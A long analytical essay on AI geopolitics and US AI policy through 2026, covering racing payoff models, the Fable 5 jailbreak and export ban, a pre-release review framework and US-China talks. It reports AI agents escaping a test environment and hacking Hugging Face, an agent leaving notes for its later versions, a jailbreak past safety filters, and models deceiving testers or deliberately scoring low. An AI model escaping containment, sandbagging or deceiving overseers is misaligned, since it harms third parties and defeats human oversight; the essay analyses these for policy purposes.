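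Nuclear weapons are an even larger obstacle. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would have to destroy, disable or intercept nearly all of its warheads, including those on submarines. AI might help by finding the submarines or by attacking the systems that control the missiles. The attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time, because nobody can rehearse it on a real enemy. If an attack has a 99% chance of stopping each of 200 warheads, independently of the others, it still has an 87% chance of letting at least one through.

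These are good arguments against expecting a lead of a few months to bring dominance, but they are weaker against a superintelligence that spends years preparing. In the debate over *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo worried that a much more capable AI would think of methods its opponents had never considered. AI superiority could also be dangerous without bringing dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even the impression that an opponent can find one's missiles undermines nuclear deterrence. A country might then put its forces on hair-trigger alert even if its rival could not find them.

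### The case against racing

A government that thinks AI will bring dominance and expects its rival to seek it may conclude that it has to get there first. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such a race is a mistake even for a government that cares only about its own country.

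They start from the usual argument for racing and then change the payoffs twice. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and higher is better.

| | Usual argument | After counting the dangers of a race | After also doubting that the winner would dominate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither country races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
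| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The first column shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of a mutual race because such a race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely. A country that is losing might start a preventive war, and everyone would have less time to guard against AI takeovers, AI-enabled coups, accumulating disruptions and gradual disempowerment.

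Making AI obey its owners would remove only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. Addressing the other dangers requires laws, negotiations and time. A race also makes safety research harder. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. Tests for dangerous behaviour lose most of their value, because a country that can't risk pausing will carry on whatever the results.

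Even in the third column, though, racing never leaves a country worse off. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. The argument therefore also requires that a country's own choice affect what its rival does. Treating the payoffs as real quantities makes it possible to calculate how strong that effect has to be. If racing makes it 90% likely that the rival will race, racing is worth 1.2 on average. Holding back is worth more only if it lowers the chance of the rival racing below 60%. With the payoffs of the usual argument, it would have to lower that chance below about 27%.

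Governments can try to strengthen the effect. If the rest of the world would sabotage or punish a country that raced alone, racing alone might be worth 2 instead of 3, and a country that expected its rival to hold back would clearly do better by holding back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer to achieve this through safety agreements with inspections and severe economic sanctions, and point out that the superpowers cooperated on some things during the Cold War. They concede that few concrete proposals for enforcing such an agreement exist so far.

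They also thought in 2025 that governments had not begun to race. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many of their best models. If so, an American decision to race could provoke the Chinese race it was meant to answer. But this evidence covers only governments. Companies had been competing intensely for years, and a government that does nothing to restrain them faces many of the dangers of a race even if it never chose to enter one.

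### What middle powers can do

Countries such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea have much to lose if the United States or China comes to dominate through AI, but they play little part in MAIM. Few could sabotage a superpower's AI project and survive a serious conflict with that country. Any of them might also prefer to leave the sabotage, and its risks, to the other superpower.

Some of them do control things that every large AI project needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips, and two of the three main suppliers of the fast memory they use are South Korean. A country in this position could put pressure on a superpower without a coalition, but how soon the pressure worked would depend on what the country withheld. Existing factories could go on making chips for years without new Dutch machines.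 A halt in memory exports would have an effect within months, though not on data centres that were already running.

These countries also depend on the governments they might want to restrain. The light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, so the US government can stop ASML's exports more easily than the Netherlands can stop America's AI projects. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence against China, and South Korea hosts American troops. So far these countries have mostly helped the leader stay ahead, which is closer to what balance-of-power theory calls bandwagoning than to balancing.

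A coalition would have more influence, and each member would be harder to punish. It could demand inspections of American and Chinese projects in return for a steady supply of parts, or build its own AI so that its members did not have to rent all their AI from a superpower. Inspections would make it easier for everyone to see a dangerous project, but building its own AI would add a third competitor to the race.

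### Domination and loss of control

Balance-of-power theorists worry about one state dominating the others, while many AI researchers worry more about everyone losing control of AI. Measures against one danger can increase the other.

When a state balances by copying the leader's technology, it joins the race. This makes it less likely that anyone dominates, but leaves both sides less time for safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country is far ahead and has time to be careful, with a 40% chance of dominating the world and a 10% chance of losing control of its AI. Its rivals then catch up by racing, which lowers the chance that anyone dominates to 10% but raises the chance that someone loses control to 30%. The total risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should welcome this, but not someone who expects loss of control to kill everyone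 and thinks people could survive domination and perhaps one day reverse it.

Balancing by obstruction, as in MAIM, could reduce both dangers because it slows the leader instead of speeding up the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the extra time could help technical research and negotiation, but that years of mutual deterrence might also make AI less safe. Each country would want AI that was good at watching, obstructing and outmanoeuvring an enemy, which may encourage the power-seeking that alignment researchers are trying to prevent. They add that countries would train AI to favour their own side even without deterrence, so it's unclear how much difference deterrence would make.

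Fear of attack would also encourage governments to move their most advanced AI into secret, heavily guarded facilities. Fewer outside scientists could then examine it, and legislators and journalists would hear about problems later, if at all. Security against foreign sabotage would also exclude most of the people who might notice if the AI started to deceive its makers.

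## US government action on AI from the 2023 executive order to the end of 2026

In November 2023, Matthew Barnett predicted that governments would adopt broad AI safety rules by default and make them stricter as AI became more capable. The American government's behaviour since then is a fair test of that prediction. Barnett argued that stories of AI catastrophe usually assume an "inattentive humanity", and that events had already shown this assumption to be false. That year, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit, and many leading AI scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, although AI had so far done little harm and hardly affected the economy.

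Stefan Schubert, who named sleepwalk bias, criticised a story in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. He replied that people understand oil spills, whereas this harm would come from a poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year.

Barnett was optimistic because he thought people plan ahead, often listen to experts, and naturally don't want AI to kill everyone. He also expected AI to improve noticeably over years, so that researchers could study each model's failures before the next arrived. His argument depends mostly on this last reason, which people who believe in a sudden or hidden danger reject.

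Oliver Habryka had told Barnett that he did not expect governments to require any tests that a deceptive AI couldn't fool. Barnett replied that he saw a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Testers might place a model in a simulated world, alter its weights to make it "drunk" and then question it, or use a second model as a lie detector. Barnett did not claim that such tests would be foolproof. If deception proved very hard to catch, he expected the evidence to accumulate and regulators to adapt. But a model that successfully deceives its testers leaves them no evidence, so regulators would learn only from failed attempts.

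He worried more about bad rules than about a lack of rules. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to break the digital locks on music and films, even for people who weren't copying anything unlawfully. Some critics blame the law for discouraging research on encryption. He thought AI regulation was coming anyway, so he advised people who fear AI to work on its quality. He also acknowledged that aggressive government action might barely change the risk of extinction.

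### One order revoked, two state laws passed

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 applied to any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The company had to tell the government about its plans, its protection against theft and the results of its safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included models that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", so this early measure covered loss of control. It gave the government information but no power to stop a release.

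President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. AI had become more capable in that time, so by Barnett's reasoning the rules should have tightened. The new administration kept one part, the institute that Biden's Commerce Department had set up to test AI models, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

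States went further than the federal government. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A year later he signed a milder one. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, roughly a millionth of investors' valuation of Anthropic in 2026. New York's governor signed a similar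 law in December 2025 that gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

These two laws came closest to what Barnett had forecast, but neither prescribes a test for deception, and a developer that doesn't look for deception will have little to report. His forecast covers another eight years. If the chance of such a rule were the same every year, three years without one would lower his probability range only to about 50–80%.

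In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have suspended state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on overriding state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats that order as the background to his order of June 2026. In the December order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so he still needed Congress or the courts. But companies deciding how much to spend on complying with California's law now had reason to wonder how long it would last.

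### Washington becomes alarmed

The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was too good at hacking for general release. The company gave it first to 12 partners, then to about 40 more American firms, so they could fix their software before criminals had anything similar. Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe in *The week that changed AI* how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took charge of the government's response, largely because he feared attacks on the financial system.

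Officials and Anthropic already distrusted each other. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in March the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". In the spring the government approved a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that these included a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

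On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models before releasing them.

### 9 to 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one new model on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners and released Fable 5 to the public. Smaller AI systems monitored each Fable 5 conversation and blocked requests that looked like hacking. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

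Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Bessent, whom he told that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's best models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, as Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

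The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

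The decision came about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, whereas the United States took five years after Covid-19 to restrict risky virus research. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect governments to be too slow partly because legislatures are slow, but no legislature took part in this decision. One cabinet secretary could sign the letter, and the one company that controlled the computers obeyed. The NSA had also been arguing for controls before anyone found the jailbreak, so the government had already done some of its deliberating.

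### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls limit what companies may send abroad, and in AI the government had used them almost entirely to restrict sales of chips. Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, with no public notice or comment. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on an existing regulation that covers goods and technology foreign military intelligence services might obtain. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick cited the risk from China, Russia and other countries of concern. His restriction nevertheless applied worldwide. It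 even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in America, because giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

Lawyers doubted that remote use of Fable 5 counted as an export, because customers send text to a data centre and get text back, and the files that contain the model never move. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggested that they did not already cover it.

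Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the reply that a rival could ask Fable 5 a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But existing rules let a company give foreigners in the United States a program in machine-readable form, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the controlled source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggests that an answer helping someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology, though this would justify a total ban only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

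One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. An agency with doubtful legal authority can still get what it wants in an emergency, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply before contesting the order. It would be harder to keep such a ban in force for years, which a lasting danger might require.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his evidence and criteria, and asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and didn't need to. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied the decision had rested on a phone call and said the government makes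 its own assessments through CAISI.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. It wrote that no company can make a model that resists every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop all new releases across the industry. It did not object to the government having such a power, but wanted a process set by law, with clear rules and a basis in technical facts.

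Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had a stake in the results, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom it shared Amazon's report, also told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the research. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The White House adviser David Sacks, however, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting its product before safety. Anthropic said that CAISI, the body Kessler credited with the government's assessments, tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

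On the public evidence, this jailbreak gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. The ban also harmed security, because it took Mythos 5 away from companies that were using it to find and repair flaws. Officials may have been less worried about this jailbreak than about a later one that unlocked all of Mythos's abilities, which would have been far more serious. That would be a reasonable ground for caution, but it would have applied equally on 9 June, when the government let the release go ahead.

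Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, cites the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps calling its product a weapon, some government will eventually believe it. Others saw an administration punishing a company it disliked. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers, which suggests its concern went beyond Anthropic. Unlike that request, the directive to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties.

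### Allies and the return of access

The ban treated allies the same as adversaries. On 14 June a European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). The European Union had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could no longer decide who used its models.

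French leaders called for faster support for the French AI company Mistral. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among those demanding that Europe have its own AI. If Europe builds it, an American safety measure will have added a competitor to the AI race.

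Talks between Anthropic and the government reached an impasse on 16 June. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model. The officials settled for less, and on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

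Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. If the filter blocked exactly 99% of attempts, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic also relies on other defences, including monitoring for repeated attempts, and says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

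The company also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious use. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

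The episode lasted 18 days. Being able to reverse a decision this easily is useful when a danger turns out to be exaggerated, and it makes officials less afraid to act early. But a government can also lift a restriction that is still needed, and in this case Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, found that the industry had returned to much the same position as before. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and the government wanted American AI to succeed, so both had strong reasons to end the ban quickly, and those reasons would be just as strong if the next warning were correct.

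### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Trump's order of 2 June was meant to make such emergencies rarer. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review in several steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and choose the score above which a model is a "covered frontier model".
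2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The government and the developer together choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early and can strengthen their defences.

A draft that Trump rejected in May set the period at 90 days instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order also rules out using the review to create a compulsory licence for new models.

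In practice, companies may find it difficult to refuse. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After the June ban, developers have to take that remark seriously. This arrangement gets cooperation quickly without a vote in Congress, but companies have to guess what officials want, and the public can't see what companies and officials have agreed.

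The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time and would not publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting the next day accepted the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the text was still secret in September. There are good reasons not to publish a hacking test, because developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But it is harder to see why the general rules have to be secret, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them equally to the administration's friends and enemies.

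People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models, which stay on their developers' computers, and not open ones, which anybody can download (*Scoop*, 2026). The government is therefore giving its closest attention to the models it could most easily switch off later. A review before release would be more useful for open models, because a letter from the Commerce Department cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

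### December 2026: weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not disclose their methods or name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

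Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard banks use online. The price of Bitcoin still fell sharply.

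This response was calmer than the one in June, and apparently better informed. Governments heard about the danger before the public did, and could start on a remedy before potential attackers knew what to look for. Like the chemical companies that replaced CFCs, they had a substitute available, since the United States had published its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024. But installing new cryptography on millions of machines takes years, and NSA advice doesn't oblige hospitals or banks to start. New cryptography also can't protect messages that spies have already recorded and may be able to decrypt.

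The early warning depended on the two companies' willingness to give it. They had good reason to, because the weaknesses threatened everyone, themselves included, and neither had to give up a product to report them. A company that found signs of deception in its own best model would have much more to lose by telling the government.

### Would these powers reach a misaligned AI?

Barnett was right that AI would get the government's attention, but each federal action in 2026 was about hackers, foreign spies or insecure software. Officials feared what people might do with AI, and none of these measures required anyone to find out whether a model had goals of its own.

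An export directive like the one of 12 June would not have stopped the research done with Agent-4, the deceptive model in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 inside the company, where the model designs its own successor. The directive would have kept Agent-4 from foreigners, but American employees could have gone on using it. Losing its foreign researchers might have slowed OpenBrain down. Rozenshtein notes that such a ban can also exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

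The voluntary review begins when a company plans to release a model, so Agent-4 might never undergo it. If it did, the hacking test would probably help somewhat, since an AI that can break into computers is also better able to escape from the ones it runs on. A high score would justify close supervision, but officials could not learn the model's intentions from it, and a model that knew about the test could deliberately score low.

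California's law fits the case better than any of the federal measures of 2026, because it covers internal use and deception. Under it, OpenBrain's safety team might have had to report its evidence within 15 days. By then, Agent-4 would have made about two more years' worth of algorithmic progress. The state could have fined the company but could not have ordered it to stop. If the federal government succeeds in overriding the law, the duty to report will disappear.

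## Calls to slow down and the US–China dialogue in 2026

The export ban of June 2026 dealt with people who might misuse AI. A month later, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's computers, though nobody had told them to. Over the following months, AI companies asked for a slowdown, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that their governments should talk, and legislators, campaigners and regulators tried to restrain AI. Hardly any of this was binding by early December.

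### The break-in at Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, an agent escaped the test environment sometime between 11 and 13 July. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the models were looking for a solution to the test, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

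Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that an autonomous AI system carried out the whole attack and that the company detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. The attacking system reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that services use to identify themselves. Hugging Face found no evidence that the AI system had tampered with its public models and datasets.

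Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Accounts differ on who noticed first. OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the models' odd activity, that Hugging Face had separately detected and stopped the attack, and that the two teams then got in touch. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources, who said OpenAI did not know what had happened until Hugging Face published its post. The sources also said that the models had behaved strangely throughout the tests, and that one agent had left notes for later versions of itself. If the sources are right, OpenAI learned what its own agents had done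 from their victim, an AI company with its own AI defences. A school or a small manufacturer might not have noticed the attack.

The break-in was a warning shot, and others in the industry reacted first. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but called for "radical transparency". Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives demanded details, including how the model had rationalised what it did. OpenAI promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, but gave no date. It later rewrote its safety rules and strengthened its monitoring.

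OpenAI made these changes voluntarily. California's reporting law may not have covered the break-in, because it applies to a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, and to deception only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The agents' behaviour was worrying mainly because of what a more capable system might do in the same situation, which is hard to write into a legal definition.

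CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) links to a report of six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" AI behaviour at OpenAI. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report of December 2026. Oliver Habryka had expected people to blame the problem on a single careless team, which is harder to do when it has occurred at more than one company.

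### AI companies ask for a slowdown

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had complained about slow institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. He wrote that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier but now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

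In July, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a coordinated framework to slow risky jumps in AI's abilities. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that both companies said they had paused their own development over safety concerns, and that they resumed work once they had new safeguards. A statement by AI employees had 1,370 signatures by late August.

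Alarm grew in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest at risks he considered reckless. On 8 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Because this is a forecast, it should already account for how people will react, so the risk if nobody acted would presumably be higher.

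Within a week, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, creating a "significant national security risk". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, slowed his company's development too and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also urged a slowdown.

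Hubinger argued in 2022 that warning shots would mainly change the behaviour of laboratories that already took the risk seriously. The events of July to September fit this fairly well. But a company that slows down voluntarily also decides when to speed up again, as both companies had already done once that year.

The US government did not join the calls to slow down. President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and said that the United States would not slow down. Vice President Vance dismissed calls for regulation.

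Other critics distrusted the people giving the warnings. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) calls talk of extinction a "highly convenient" way for executives to avoid discussing the harm their products already do. She finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She also notes that the people who profit from AI would probably profit from investment in AI safety.

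Lennard is right that a large company can benefit from a slowdown, especially if the rules keep smaller competitors from catching up. But her suspicion doesn't explain why Coxon gave up his job. She also mentions that AI share prices had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which would be surprising if the warnings were marketing. The break-in at Hugging Face happened regardless of anyone's motives, and Hugging Face was the first company to report it. Executives can exaggerate a real danger for selfish reasons, so we can't judge the size of the danger from their motives.

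### Why slowing down alone is hard

Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one countries face in the usual argument for an AI race. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| | The rival slows down | The rival carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You slow down** | 3 for each of you | 0 for you, 4 for the rival |
| **You carry on** | 4 for you, 0 for the rival | 1 for each of you |

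Carrying on pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies carry on and get 1 each instead of 3.

A government can change this by penalising every company that carries on. With a penalty of 2, carrying on is worth 2 when the rival slows down and −1 when it doesn't. Slowing down is still worth 3 or 0, so it becomes the better choice in both cases. Any penalty larger than 1 has this effect, and each company might welcome it as long as it applied to the others too. Amodei and Altman could therefore sincerely want a slowdown and still want governments to organise it.

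The September announcements show that the table is too simple in implying that nobody would slow down alone. Companies can slow down a little, and one that is well ahead may lose almost nothing by doing so. A chief executive who thinks the next model might be uncontrollable also has less to gain from finishing it first. These reasons for slowing down alone weaken as the delay gets longer and the rivals get closer.

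A national law would solve the problem only inside one country, and no authority can fine both the United States and China. If Congress slowed every American company while China's companies carried on, the United States would be in the top right-hand square of the table.

However, governments deal with each other repeatedly, so each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Suppose they face the choices in the table every month, and each will carry on permanently once it catches the other cheating. Suppose also that the contest has a 10% chance of ending each month, perhaps because someone has won it. A country that secretly carries on gets 4 a month until the other finds out, and 1 a month after that. With these numbers, a country gains by cheating only if it can keep the cheating secret for at least 11 months. If the monthly chance of the contest ending is 30%, four months is enough.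 The faster AI develops, the sooner each government would need to be able to catch the other cheating.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

In May, before the break-in at Hugging Face, Trump visited China and agreed with President Xi Jinping that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At talks that month, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

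Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the first day, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on the risks of AI.

At the summit, the two countries committed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text, quoted alongside the American one in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The next exchange is due "by" November 2026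 in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text.

The larger gap is that both texts omit details of how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each country would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

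Some people involved on the Chinese side saw the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person close to the Chinese negotiators who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to deal with specific questions in November. The commentary suggests that the countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try cooperating with China first, since Washington might be slow.

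American officials were more concerned with limiting the dialogue. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but value AI so much as a means of competing that they find it very hard to take aggressive action together.

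The incident channel is still worth having. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the channel would do little about the dilemma in the table, because reporting an accident doesn't prove that a country's companies have slowed down. A government also has to know about an accident to report it. If Reuters' sources are right about July, OpenAI could not have told the US government what its agents were doing, so the government could not have told Beijing.

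A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It is unclear whether the next exchange took place on time. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

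Washington might count this meeting as the promised exchange. But on 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for that month. There seems to be no public report of officials meeting separately before the month ended. The article, by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

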